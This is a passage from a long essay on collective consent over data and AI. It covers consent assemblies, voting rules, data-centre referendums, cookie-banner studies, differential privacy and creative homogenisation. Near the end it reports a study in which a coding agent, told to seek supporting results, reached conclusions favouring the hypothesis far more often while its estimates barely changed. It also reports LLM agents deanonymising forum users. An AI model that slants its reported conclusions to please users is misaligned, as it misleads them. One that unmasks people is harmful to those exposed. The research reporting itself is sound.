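An ordinary election gives people little control over any one AI system. Londoners who dislike facial recognition have to weigh it against housing and transport when they choose a mayor, and the cameras keep running in the meantime. Under collective consent, the police could not switch on the cameras until residents agreed. Residents could also set terms, such as limits on who goes on the watchlist, and could later withdraw their permission.

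One Wisconsin community gave itself this kind of power in November 2026. Any development there costing more than $450 million will need voter approval, as Trapnell reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

A group's decision binds every member, even one who would have accepted what the group refused. This conflicts with Mill's point that people know their own interests best, and with the principle that nobody should use a person without her own permission. Collective consent is therefore easiest to defend where separate choices are impossible, as with a street camera. It is much harder to defend for data such as a viewing history, which one customer can share while another keeps hers private.

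### The consent of Indigenous peoples

The oldest legal model of group consent is free, prior and informed consent, which comes from Indigenous peoples' rights over land. It means that a people decides on a project without pressure, before it starts and with enough information to judge it.

Australia's *Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act* (1976) is an early example. A company that wants to explore for minerals on Aboriginal land needs the consent of a Land Council, a public body that represents the traditional owners. The council may agree only if it is satisfied that the owners understand the proposal and consent to it as a group. They decide by their own traditional process or, if they have none for such decisions, by one they adopt. The council must also consult other Aboriginal communities that the project may affect. A refusal normally keeps the company out for five years,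 though the government can override it in the national interest. Since 1987 the owners have had to use their veto before exploration begins. Once exploration has begun, they can negotiate the terms of a mine but cannot refuse it.

The *United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2007) calls on states to consult Indigenous peoples "in order to obtain" their consent before approving projects on their land. The declaration is not binding, and governments dispute whether those words amount to a veto. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further and required Suriname to obtain the Saramaka people's consent to large projects that would have a major impact on their territory.

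Indigenous groups now claim similar rights over data about their land, people, language and traditional knowledge. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected hundreds of hours of spoken Māori and used them to train its own speech recognition software. It has refused to sell the recordings to outside companies, and it licenses its data on the condition that Māori benefit.

This model may not transfer easily to groups such as the users of a social network, who have no body that can speak for them. As Tennison points out, Indigenous nations often already have such bodies.

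### How a consent assembly would work

One solution is to create a representative body for each decision. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose "consent assemblies" based on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study a public question and make recommendations. Ireland has used citizens' assemblies to consider same-sex marriage and abortion. A consent assembly would work as follows:

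1. A company or regulator submits a written request explaining what it wants to do with people's data, why, and with what likely effects.
2. A neutral organiser, such as a data protection authority, invites a random sample of people and draws the members by lot. The assembly should match the population in age, gender and other characteristics, including attitudes to privacy.
3. The members hear from the company and from independent experts, then discuss the request and, ideally, negotiate terms.
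4. They accept the request, accept it with conditions, or refuse it. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support.
5. When the technology or the law changes, a new assembly with different members reconsiders the decision.

Each assembly would consider a purpose, such as advertising, to limit the number of assemblies. It could then set different terms for different kinds of company.

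Kyi and colleagues used speculative design, a method of imagining future institutions in detail, and asked an expert on citizens' assemblies to review two fictional cases. In one, the assembly lets websites record visitors' behaviour to improve their design, but not to run advertising experiments or build addictive features. In the other, it refuses to let a start-up train an image generator on photographs that people uploaded before they could have foreseen such a use. The cases make the proposal easier to understand, but Kyi and colleagues did not test it on anyone, so the cases are not evidence of what real members would accept or doubt.

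Kyi and colleagues cite a study of real citizens' assemblies in which three-quarters of proposed policies had the support of more than 90% of members. Reaching 75% support therefore looks realistic. However, an assembly that writes its own recommendations can probably soften them until nearly everybody agrees, which is harder with a company's request. If an assembly split 60 to 40 against a project, it would presumably make no recommendation, and existing law would apply. Under Article 88bis, for example, the company could often go ahead.

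Kyi and colleagues acknowledge that assemblies would take time, that companies might try to manipulate them, and that individuals would lose some autonomy. They would therefore let people opt out of an assembly's decision, making that decision a default. This works well enough for a website that can stop recording one visitor, but badly for the photographs, because a woman who appears in a friend's picture may not know that the platform has it.

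The GDPR is another obstacle because it requires consent to be specific and treats it as the individual's own choice. Kyi and colleagues suggest writing assemblies' decisions into industry codes of conduct, and perhaps one day adding a new legal ground for using data.

### Three reasons for a group to refuse

An assembly that still disagrees after discussion needs a rule for turning its members' opinions into a decision. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies such rules mathematically. In its model, *n* people each rank a list of options and mark the ones they accept. No one can accept one option and reject another that they rank higher. The group may consent to all, some or none of the options.

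Dong and colleagues identify three reasons for withholding consent, and give a rule for each:

| Reason to refuse an option | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Too few people accept it | The option fails if fewer than a fixed share of the *n* people accept it, such as half. |
| It imposes a disproportionate cost on a minority | A coalition of *s* people blocks the option if all of them reject it and all of them prefer more than a share 1 − *s*/*n* of the options to it. |
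| A clearly better option exists | For each pair of options, count the people who accept only the first, plus those who reject both but prefer the first. Then do the same for the second. The higher count wins. An option fails unless it beats or ties with every other option, directly or through a chain of such comparisons. |

The minority rule gives a united group power in proportion to its size. If 30% of people share the same strong objections, they can block roughly the 30% of options they consider worst. The economist Hervé Moulin showed that minorities cannot have more power than this without a risk that every option will be blocked. Dong and colleagues prove that their rule blocks no more than any rule that gives a united minority this much protection, makes clear who blocked each option and meets some basic consistency conditions.

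Suppose ten residents consider four uses of video from their street cameras: training facial recognition software (A), counting traffic (B), finding broken street lights (C) and detecting people who have fallen (D). Seven accept A, while the other three reject it and rank it last.

Under simple majority approval, A passes by seven votes to three. Under the minority rule, the three objectors can block A because they prefer B, C and D to it. Those three are 3/4 = 0.75 of the options, and the objectors need more than 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Two objectors could not block A, because they would need more than 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

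The result also depends on who writes the list. If the organiser drops D, the three objectors prefer only 2/3 = 0.667 of the options to A. That is less than 0.7, so A passes even though nobody has changed her mind. If B and C were also kinds of facial recognition that the objectors hated, the objectors could still block only one of the four options. A company that wants a group's consent should therefore not draft the options.

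The minority rule can also pass an option that almost everyone rejects for different reasons, because it blocks an option only if the objectors largely agree on what they would prefer. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend a variant that replaces *n* in the rule with the number of people who accept the option. In the example, the three objectors would then block A if they preferred more than 1 − 3/7 = 0.57 of the options to it, which they do with or without D on the list. The variant also blocks any option that fewer than half of the people accept. Combining it with the rule about better options satisfies all three principles. For instance, if all ten residents accepted B and no other option had unanimous support, only B would pass.

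Dong and colleagues tested these rules on five datasets. One contained 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, majority approval passed at least one answer that the minority rule would have blocked. In 52, the original minority rule passed an answer that lacked majority support. The recommended variant made neither mistake in any of the five datasets, as the proofs guarantee.

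These tests show that the rules often give different results when applied to realistic opinions, but not which rule people would consider fair. Nobody in the tests was deciding what would happen to their own data. The model also assumes that people report their views honestly. Once residents know that ranking A last helps to block it, some who only mildly dislike it will rank it last.

### Collective data rights and data trusts

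Tennison wants communities to have legal rights over AI systems that affect them, even when the systems don't use their personal data. Her campaign group, Connected by Data, asked the law firm AWO to examine three hypothetical British cases. In the first, the police use anonymous crime statistics to decide where to patrol, and send more officers to areas with many ethnic minority residents. In the second, a train company uses an algorithm to raise fares when demand is high. In the third, a social network's software removes lawful posts, including LGBTQ+ content.

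The community could not prevent the use of the system in any of these cases. Residents could challenge the police in court, but they would have to act within three months and would need at least £20,000 to £30,000.

Tennison proposes that communities have rights before a system is in use, such as refusing consent or helping to assess its effects, and afterwards, such as demanding an independent review and redress. They would also have a right to know that a system exists and how it works. She thinks it would be easy to require organisations to consult the people affected, but much harder to give communities control over data, partly because somebody would have to define each community.

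Exceptions could also make a right to refuse almost useless. Tennison considers a rule modelled on the GDPR, under which an organisation would not need a community's consent if it had a legal obligation, a public task or a legitimate interest. She finds that this would exempt all three of AWO's cases.

In a data trust, a trustee would manage data, or people's legal rights over it, for the benefit of a group, and could refuse consent on the group's behalf. In 2020 an Indian government committee recommended a version of this for non-personal data, which India has not adopted. Its "data trustees" could have demanded useful data on a community's behalf but could not have stopped harmful uses.

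A trust also has to choose whom it serves. Tennison distinguishes the people who supply data from the people its use affects. A trust set up by tattoo enthusiasts would have a duty to Adam, who posted his picture, but not to Ben, whom the police detained because of it. In a biobank, which stores genetic samples for research, donors' representatives could decide what to collect, while representatives of patients and the public could decide who may use it.

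A trustee may also be less generous than the people she represents. A patient can share her records to help strangers even when this goes against her own interests, but a trustee who must put those interests first might have to refuse.

### The votes on data centres

In November 2026 many American communities refused AI infrastructure by direct vote. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters went against data centres in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped the centres, as Giella reported in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

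The objections included water and electricity use, noise and the amount of land, none of which involves personal data.

Some votes were only advisory, and others set conditions. In Perry, Ohio, more than 87% of voters agreed that developers who want local tax breaks must first offer the village financial guarantees, according to *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026). The measure also required noise limits. This is close to the conditional consent that Kyi and colleagues imagine, except that voters did not spend months studying and discussing the issue beforehand.

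A community can refuse in this way only if the law provides a procedure. In Frederick County, Maryland, a judge ruled that residents could not vote on a data centre zone because the county's charter does not allow referendums on ordinances (Law360, *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*).

### Who counts as the group

The result can depend on who is included in the group. Voters in one town can reject a data centre to avoid its noise, but new power lines for a data centre in the next town may still raise their electricity bills. People elsewhere who would have used the rejected data centre's computing power have no vote either. If every town considers only the harm to itself, all of them may refuse a data centre that would have done more good than harm. Perry's approach partly answers this objection, because a developer whose project is valuable enough can offer a town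 better terms.

Another problem is that some communities have more power to refuse than others. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects the votes to a fight that Black environmental organisers have waged for years. If well-organised towns keep data centres out, developers may turn to places where residents have less money for campaigns or no right to a referendum.

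Majorities can also ignore minorities inside the group. The legal scholar Asaf Lubin warns that collective data rights could create "unjust collectives" of this kind. Tennison replies that AI systems mostly suit the majority already, and that people want collective rights so that minorities can protect themselves. Her reply works if the rights belong to the groups that a system harms, but not if a whole city votes on police patrols, since residents of quiet districts could outvote the neighbourhood where officers stop and search people. Kyi and colleagues would hold separate assemblies for some groups, such as women and racialised people in the image generator case, but someone still has to decide what happens when two assemblies disagree.

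### What dissenters are owed

A member who loses the vote can reasonably ask for an exemption if the group can grant one without undoing its decision. If it cannot, a rule like that of Dong and colleagues at least gives extra weight to objections that a minority strongly shares. She should also keep the rights that no majority can give away. For example, a town could not accept biased face matching on behalf of its Black residents. Money can make up for some losses, such as a fall in the value of her house, but it is much harder to say whether a majority may impose a grave risk on her.

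Some dissenters wanted the group to say yes. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% of voters approved a ban on data centres that need more than 25 megawatts. The other 20% may have hoped for jobs or tax revenue. They can fairly ask to reopen the question if a developer makes a better offer, much as a mining company in the Northern Territory can usually ask again after five years.

Trenton changed its zoning rules in 2025 to allow data centres, and the property developer Prologis says the city then approved its plans for a 250-megawatt site. Nine days after the vote, Prologis sued, arguing that the city could not apply the ban to a project that already had permits and was largely built. Lawyers for local taxpayers disagree, according to *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban* (Nissley, 2026). Building work was still going on four days after Prologis sued, according to *Prologis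 sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (Knobel, 2026).

Courts sometimes rule against developers. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a temporary ban on data centers, though the developer can sue again. The judge dismissed the case partly because the developer had been inconsistent about which property interest it was claiming.

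The GDPR's rule that withdrawing consent affects only future use is hard to apply to a half-finished building. If a town could never withdraw its consent, one council's approval would bind residents for decades. But if it could withdraw at any time without paying, developers would have little reason to ask for consent or keep to its terms. A fair compromise would let the town refuse new projects freely but require it to compensate a developer when it stops a project it had approved.

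## Whether refusing consent protects anyone

Someone who clicks "reject" on a website usually can't tell whether the click achieved anything, whereas a town that votes against a data centre can at least see whether anyone builds it. The user may have misunderstood the question, or the site may have ignored her answer. Even if neither happened, the company may learn the same things about her from other people.

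### What people understand when they agree

In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. Each parent saw the app's privacy policy in one of six designs, took a six-question quiz on it, and decided whether to consent. Those who got the policy as plain text spent a median of 10 seconds on it, and only 17.4% answered at least five questions correctly.

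Three of the designs let parents consent whatever their quiz score. In those groups, 107 of the 110 parents who failed the quiz consented, as did 31 of the 32 who passed. The decision was hypothetical and the app looked harmless, so even a careful reader had little reason to refuse. But a real company would have the same record of consent from parents who passed and parents who failed, and could not tell from it who had understood.

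An eye-tracking study, *Designing for Understanding* (2026), found similar habits. Its participants looked at the text of a privacy policy for six to eight seconds on average, depending on the layout.

Cofone (2025), in *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 1*, points out that privacy policies do not show how a company will combine data or what it will infer. Even a person who read every policy in full would therefore not learn what she most needs to know. Cofone concludes that mass online agreements hardly count as consent, not that consent is unimportant.

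### Refusals that never take effect

The best recent evidence on cookie banners comes from *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025). Cookies are small files that let websites recognise a returning browser. The researchers recruited 563 American internet users, who installed a browser extension. For a week, the extension showed them its own banners, with designs that varied at random, and passed on their choices to the websites that allowed it.

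During ordinary browsing, people shown a neutral cookie banner accepted all cookies 61% of the time, rejected them 14% of the time and closed the banner without choosing 22% of the time. When the banner hid "reject all" behind a settings button, rejections fell by 9.4 percentage points, or about two-thirds. Changing the colours or order of the buttons had much less effect.

Many people therefore want to share their data, or at least don't mind, and trickery alone doesn't explain their consent. A bigger problem is that about 52% of participants thought closing the banner meant rejecting cookies, while most American websites treat it as acceptance. In an earlier study cited in *Senseful Consense* (2026), 68% of users ignored or closed the banner and only 5.3% rejected all cookies, so how a website treats people who don't choose can matter more than the wording of its buttons.

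British patients seem to make a similar mistake. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,279 adults, in which 27% thought they had opted out of letting the NHS use their data for purposes such as research, when the official opt-out rate was 5.62%. The survey covered the whole UK and may have attracted unusually engaged people, but that would hardly explain a gap of more than 20 points. Another 36% did not know that they could opt out.

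The survey also suggests that people who opt out don't necessarily oppose the use of their data. Among those who said they were comfortable with the use of their own data, 41% believed they had opted out.

### What generative AI adds

*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) identifies three further problems with people's consent to the use of their data in generative AI.

They call the first the scope problem. A voice actor who agrees to narrate audiobooks cannot foresee everything a model might later make her voice say, from financial advice to hate speech. The law can reduce this problem by requiring separate consent for particular outputs, as the EU's nudification ban does. That works when the output shows or imitates an identifiable person, but it does not help a blogger whose posts made a model slightly better at writing, because no particular output can be attributed to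 her.

The temporality problem is that a person gives consent on one day, but the model may use what it learned for years. When Meta began training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts in May 2025, the Hamburg data protection authority told users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that an objection would affect only future training, because nobody could remove their data's influence from a finished model. Researchers have tried to make such removal possible, for example by dividing the training data into portions and training a separate part of the model on each, so that a withdrawal means retraining only one part. Pistilli and Trevelin note that this is hard to do at scale and cannot take back anything the model has already produced.

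The third problem, the "autonomy trap", is that consent can reduce a person's later choices. Someone who shares her financial history may help build a model that a lender later uses to refuse her a loan. This is true, but it is a weak argument against consenting, because if she had refused, the lender would have built almost the same model from other people's histories and could still have turned her down.

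### What friends and relatives reveal

Meta's training plan was a simple case of the same difficulty. A user could object without giving a reason, but according to the Hamburg authority, her objection did not cover photographs of her or posts about her on other people's accounts. She could only ask those people to object too or to delete the material. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta said it could keep processing such information.

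Friends can reveal something about a person without mentioning her. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2019), Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell analysed more than 30 million posts by 13,905 Twitter users to estimate the highest accuracy any method could reach in predicting a user's next words. Posts by the user's contacts alone were enough to reach about 95% of that accuracy, and posts by eight or nine contacts were as useful for prediction as the user's own. This is a theoretical limit on predicting words, so it does not prove that anyone could work out a person's illness or politics this way, but it suggests that staying off a platform hides less than people expect.

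The evidence from DNA is more concrete. Relatives share long stretches of DNA, so investigators can match an unidentified person's sample to a cousin who has joined a genealogy website, then use family trees to identify the person. In 2018 California police used this method to find Joseph DeAngelo, the Golden State Killer. Few people would defend his right to stay hidden, but the method works on innocent people too. *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (Erlich et al., 2018) reports using it to identify a woman who had given her DNA anonymously to a research project.

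Researchers studied a database of 1.28 million people and estimated that about 60% of searches for Americans of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. Once a database covered about 2% of a population, nearly everyone in that population would have such a match, even if the other 98% had all refused to join.

### Where differential privacy draws the line

In computer science, differential privacy is a precise way to separate what a person reveals by taking part from what others reveal anyway. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006).

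Suppose a procedure *M* takes a database and publishes a result, after adding some random noise. *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

The designer chooses *ε*, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. If *ε* is 0.1, then *e*^0.1 is about 1.105, so one person's participation can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. For example, an insurer might raise a man's premium because of a published result. If that result has a 40% chance of appearing without his record, it has at most a 44.2% chance with his record.

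Dwork and Roth explain the limits of this promise in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014) with the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a man smokes reads the study and raises his premium. The study has harmed him financially, though it may also persuade him to quit. The financial harm would have occurred whether or not he took part.

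Suppose the study followed 2,000 smokers and 300 of them developed lung cancer, a risk of 15%. If one smoker had refused to take part, the study would have found 299 or 300 cases among the other 1,999, a risk of 14.96% or 15.01%. No insurer would change its prices over that difference. To make the published count differentially private with *ε* = 0.1, the researchers could add random noise that typically shifts it by about 10 cases either way. The estimated risk would then usually fall between about 14.5% and 15.5%, and the smoker would still pay more for insurance.

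So refusal protects a person only against what her own record adds, not against what other people's records show about people like her. The protection weakens as more records are involved. For a group of *k* people, the factor in the definition becomes *e*^(*kε*). With *ε* = 0.1, that is about 1.65 for five relatives and about 148 for 50. A procedure can therefore hide what a few relatives reveal about someone, but not what thousands of smokers have in common, which the study must reveal to be useful.

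If a hospital actually analysed its records with a small *ε*, a patient who refused would gain very little privacy, because including her record would have revealed very little more about her. She might still object to being used for other people's projects, and adding noise doesn't address that objection. If a developer trains a model without such a guarantee, the model may memorise her record and repeat it, so refusing can protect her a good deal.

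The smoker has one other defence, which is to hide his smoking from the insurer. To infer anything about him, the insurer needs both a general pattern, which the study supplies, and some fact about him. Hiding the fact works unless a friend's photograph shows him with a cigarette, or the insurer takes his silence as evidence that he smokes. In Viljoen's example of the gang tattoo, the fact about Ben is harder to hide because it is a tattoo on his skin.

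### Identifying people from their own writing

Language models are good at inferring facts about a person from patterns in what other people have written. Staab and colleagues (2024) gave models the posts of 520 real Reddit users and asked them to infer eight traits, such as age, income and location. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. *SPARC* (2026) notes that the models did this without relying on text memorised in training. In one example, a user complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and the model guesses Melbourne, a city known for that manoeuvre. The user never named the city, but the model had learned about hook turns from other people's writing.

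Newer systems can also name the person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the identifying details, and gave the descriptions to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publish their LinkedIn page are easier to find than most. But the low cost matters because hiding among millions of uninteresting accounts used to be good protection.

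Removing names from a text does not reliably stop AI systems from identifying the person behind it. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews based on real people who had discussed themselves publicly on Reddit. The best systems identified 47% to 48% of these people. Wen and Li then took a sample of the interviews where systems had succeeded and masked the names of people, places and organisations. At least one system still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample. Telling the models to respect privacy worked better, and in one test it cut accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the model had already found the name during its search.

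Models can identify some authors without searching. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed models a single text and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Nobody had ever published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It recognised the reviewers from their other writing.

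Refusal looks more useful in these tests than in the cases of the smoker and the cousin, because identifying someone depends heavily on that person's own record. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, named the author of 92% of stories by writers it reported knowing well, but of fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing at all. Someone who has published almost nothing online is still fairly safe from this kind of identification.

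The refusal has to come early, though. A reviewer who deletes her old blog today does not remove it from existing models, as Desai and colleagues point out, and having an AI rewrite her text before she submits it helps only partly. If she had kept her blog out of training data but left it online, a system like those Wen and Li tested could still have searched for it. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a tool that traces each inferred trait to the posts that revealed it, so that people can rewrite or remove those posts.

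### What opt-outs do to the people who remain

When some people refuse to be tracked, those who still allow it can become easier to follow. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) studied this in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, using data from a company that tracked visitors to online travel sites before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. The company could observe about 12.5% fewer consumers afterward, but it could track the remaining ones for longer.

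Their explanation is that, before the GDPR, privacy-conscious people often deleted their cookies. Someone who did so after each visit looked like several customers who each came once, which added false histories to the company's data. Under the GDPR, these people could opt out, which removed them from the data. The remaining histories were more accurate, and the average remaining consumer was worth more to advertisers, which offset part of the company's losses.

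Opting out probably protected the people who did it, and better than deleting cookies had, but it didn't protect anyone else. Part of the change is only in the average, since the remaining consumers may have been just as easy to track before. Still, the company did not become significantly worse at predicting what people would buy, so the refusals did little to limit what it could learn about consumers in general. In the price model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a person who refuses also loses privacy through other people's data.

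### Whether better design would fix consent

Defenders of consent can reply that much of this evidence counts against badly designed consent forms rather than against consent itself. The law can forbid websites from hiding the "reject" button, and the EU's Digital Services Act already bans manipulative designs on online platforms.

Farronato and colleagues estimated what such reforms would be worth to American users. Banning manipulative banners, while treating a closed banner as acceptance, would gain each user about $0.60 a week compared with current practice. Making sure people knew what closing the banner meant would add $0.20. Letting people choose once in their browser, instead of on every site, would add a further $3.70, mostly by saving time. In a later summary, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) report a smaller advantage for browser controls, which improve welfare 150% more than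 a ban on manipulative designs.

When all the banners were neutral, only 30.8% of participants varied their choices between sites. This seems to weaken the objection that a single browser setting cannot reflect different feelings about a bank and a newspaper. Some places are also writing browser signals into law. From January 2027, California will require browsers to offer a setting that tells websites not to sell or share the user's data.

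Defaults have an even stronger effect, but it is unclear whose choice they express. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million websites in five European countries for signals telling AI developers not to train on their content. On web platforms that switched the signal on automatically, 60% to 95% of sites had one, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to switch it on themselves. In the Czech sample, platform defaults produced 78% of opt-outs.

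A protective default works, but most of those Czech opt-outs record a decision by a software company. The site owners may never have noticed it, and the people whose names and photographs appear on the sites had no part in it. The same is true of a default that favours acceptance. Farronato and colleagues found that users do best when closing a banner counts as acceptance, because most of them would accept anyway. The GDPR would not recognise that as consent, since it requires a statement or a clear action. A legislature that sets the default is making a public decision about data and letting individuals opt out of it.

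Companies could also check that people understand. In the other three designs that Ma and colleagues tested, parents who failed the quiz reviewed the material and tried again, and those who failed twice could not consent. The most successful of the three used a short series of timed slides, and 26 of its 48 parents had passed by the second attempt. The other 22 could not have used the app with their child, even if they wanted to. Excluding that many parents may be acceptable for a medical trial, but probably not for an alphabet game.

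These repairs can partly fix the first failure, in which people agree without understanding or believe they have refused when they haven't. They do almost nothing about what other people's data reveals about a person. A perfect browser signal would not remove a person's cousins from a genealogy database, and a fully informed smoker would still face the higher premium. Farronato and colleagues explicitly leave the effects of other people's data out of their estimates.

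A smoker would need a rule that limits how much insurers can raise his premiums. For individual health insurance, American law lets insurers charge smokers up to 50% more and forbids them to set prices by a customer's medical history. These limits protect him whether or not he ever took part in a study.

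## Whether acceptable individual uses of AI add up to social harm

A limit on insurance premiums protects a smoker from what other people's records reveal about him. AI may also leave people worse off without revealing anything about them, if many people use it in ways that are harmless on their own. Everyone could then regret the result, even though they all chose freely and with full information.

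### How harmless acts add up

The philosopher Joel Feinberg called such cases accumulative harms in *Harm to Others* (1984). Pollution is the usual example. In *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*, Thomas and Bartolo (2022) borrow Smuha's example of a refinery, where a single release of waste may do little harm but many releases add up. Harm from the lawful diet videos in Lund's analysis could build up in the same way.

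Suppose all 10,000 adults in a town subscribe to its newspaper for £60 a year, mostly for the cinema times and football results. The paper needs 6,000 subscribers to pay its reporters, who also scrutinise the council. Each resident values that scrutiny at £200 a year and benefits from it whether or not she subscribes. Then an AI assistant starts providing cinema times and football results for free, and people cancel their subscriptions.

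The first 4,000 cancellations do no damage because 6,000 subscribers remain, but one more closes the paper. If 7,000 people cancel, none of them could have saved it by staying, since the other 6,999 would still have cancelled. Every resident saves £60 but loses scrutiny worth £200, so each is £140 worse off. Nobody deceived them, and the assistant needed no data about them.

A reader may still have a reason to stay. Shelly Kagan argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that in cases like this a person should consider the chance that her act will be decisive. If a reader thinks that the number of other cancellations is equally likely to be anything from 3,000 to 4,999, the chance that it is exactly 4,000 is 1 in 2,000. Cancelling would then cost her 10p of scrutiny on average, but it would cost the town £1,000 (10,000 × £200 ÷ 2,000). A generous reader would therefore keep paying, while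 one who thinks only of herself would cancel, saving £60 at an expected cost of 10p. If she is sure that 7,000 others will leave, she has no reason to stay even if she is generous.

(Real newspapers usually shrink before they close, so each cancellation may do a tiny amount of damage instead of none. The readers' incentives are much the same.)

### Better stories that are more alike

Creative writing is the best-studied case in which AI might help each user and still harm the group. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story. They randomly assigned the writers to work alone, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI. Writers with access to five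 ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than those who worked alone, and the least creative writers gained most.

The AI-assisted stories also resembled one another more. The researchers converted each story into numbers representing its meaning and compared it with the average of the other stories in its group. On a 100-point scale, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 with five. These increases are about a tenth of the gap between the most and least typical stories by people who worked alone. Doshi and Hauser compared this to a social dilemma, because each writer has a reason to use AI, but readers then get less variety.

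Later research mostly supports the finding but suggests the effect is modest. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six measurements and found a large loss of diversity, 0.86 standard deviations. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) used 61 measurements from 19 studies and found a small loss. An abstract of their analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, puts it at 0.33 standard deviations. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* reports that they also found a small effect outside the laboratory.

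Whether individual uses of AI add up to social harm depends largely on what people ask the AI to do. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had 644 people write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Some worked alone, some received ideas from AI, and others wrote their own metaphor and used AI only to help explain it. Receiving ideas from AI made the metaphors more alike. When AI helped only with the explanation, the metaphors were about as varied as those of people who worked alone, although the explanations became more similar in style.

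Writers had an incentive to use AI ideas, because raters found the metaphors of people who had received them more apt and better explained. AI help with the explanation alone preserved variety, but non-native English speakers gained nothing significant from it, so they had little reason to choose it.

Two other studies found no narrowing. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) extended the 2024 story experiment, using ideas from ten AI characters with different backgrounds and tastes. The assisted stories were no more alike than the unassisted ones, but with only 97 stories, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

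In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents a question that 73 human teams had already studied: whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Over 20 runs each, one agent used methods as varied as the human teams' and the other ran nearly three times as many analyses. But when the researchers told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis, one agent's estimates hardly changed, while the share of runs in which it concluded that the hypothesis was supported rose from 10% to 90%. Varied methods therefore offer little protection against biased conclusions if many users want the same answer.

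### Why early users may do no harm

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for how variety changes as more people use the same AI. They measure the diversity of a collection by the average difference between two works picked at random, from 0 for identical works upwards. Let *H* be the average difference between two works made without AI, *A* the difference between two made with it, and *M* the difference between one of each. If a share *x* of people use AI, diversity is

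(1 − *x*)²*H* + *x*²*A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*M*.

The three weights are the chances of picking two unassisted works, two assisted works, or one of each. Take invented values of 0.6 for *H* and 0.4 for *A*, and two possible values for *M*:

| Share of people using AI | Diversity if *M* = 0.55 | Diversity if *M* = 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 25% | 0.569 | 0.606 |
| 50% | 0.525 | 0.575 |
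| 75% | 0.469 | 0.506 |
| All | 0.400 | 0.400 |

In the middle column, the last quarter of users reduce diversity more than twice as much as the first quarter. In the right-hand column, the first users increase it because AI-assisted works are still unusual. This happens whenever *M* is greater than *H*. The same use of AI can add variety while it is rare and reduce it once it is common, so nobody can judge it by looking at one user.

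Nguyen and colleagues tested this on short stories and on scientific hypotheses, such as why stars might be disappearing from the sky. Diversity fell most steeply when they assumed that users copied the AI's answer. When people took ideas from the AI but wrote the final answer themselves, their hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and their stories were slightly less varied. Using five models and a range of characters also helped in most cases, and diversity sometimes peaked at partial adoption, as in the right-hand column. But the researchers simulated adoption by mixing works from separate groups, rather than observing people decide whether to use AI.

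### Many employers and one screening company

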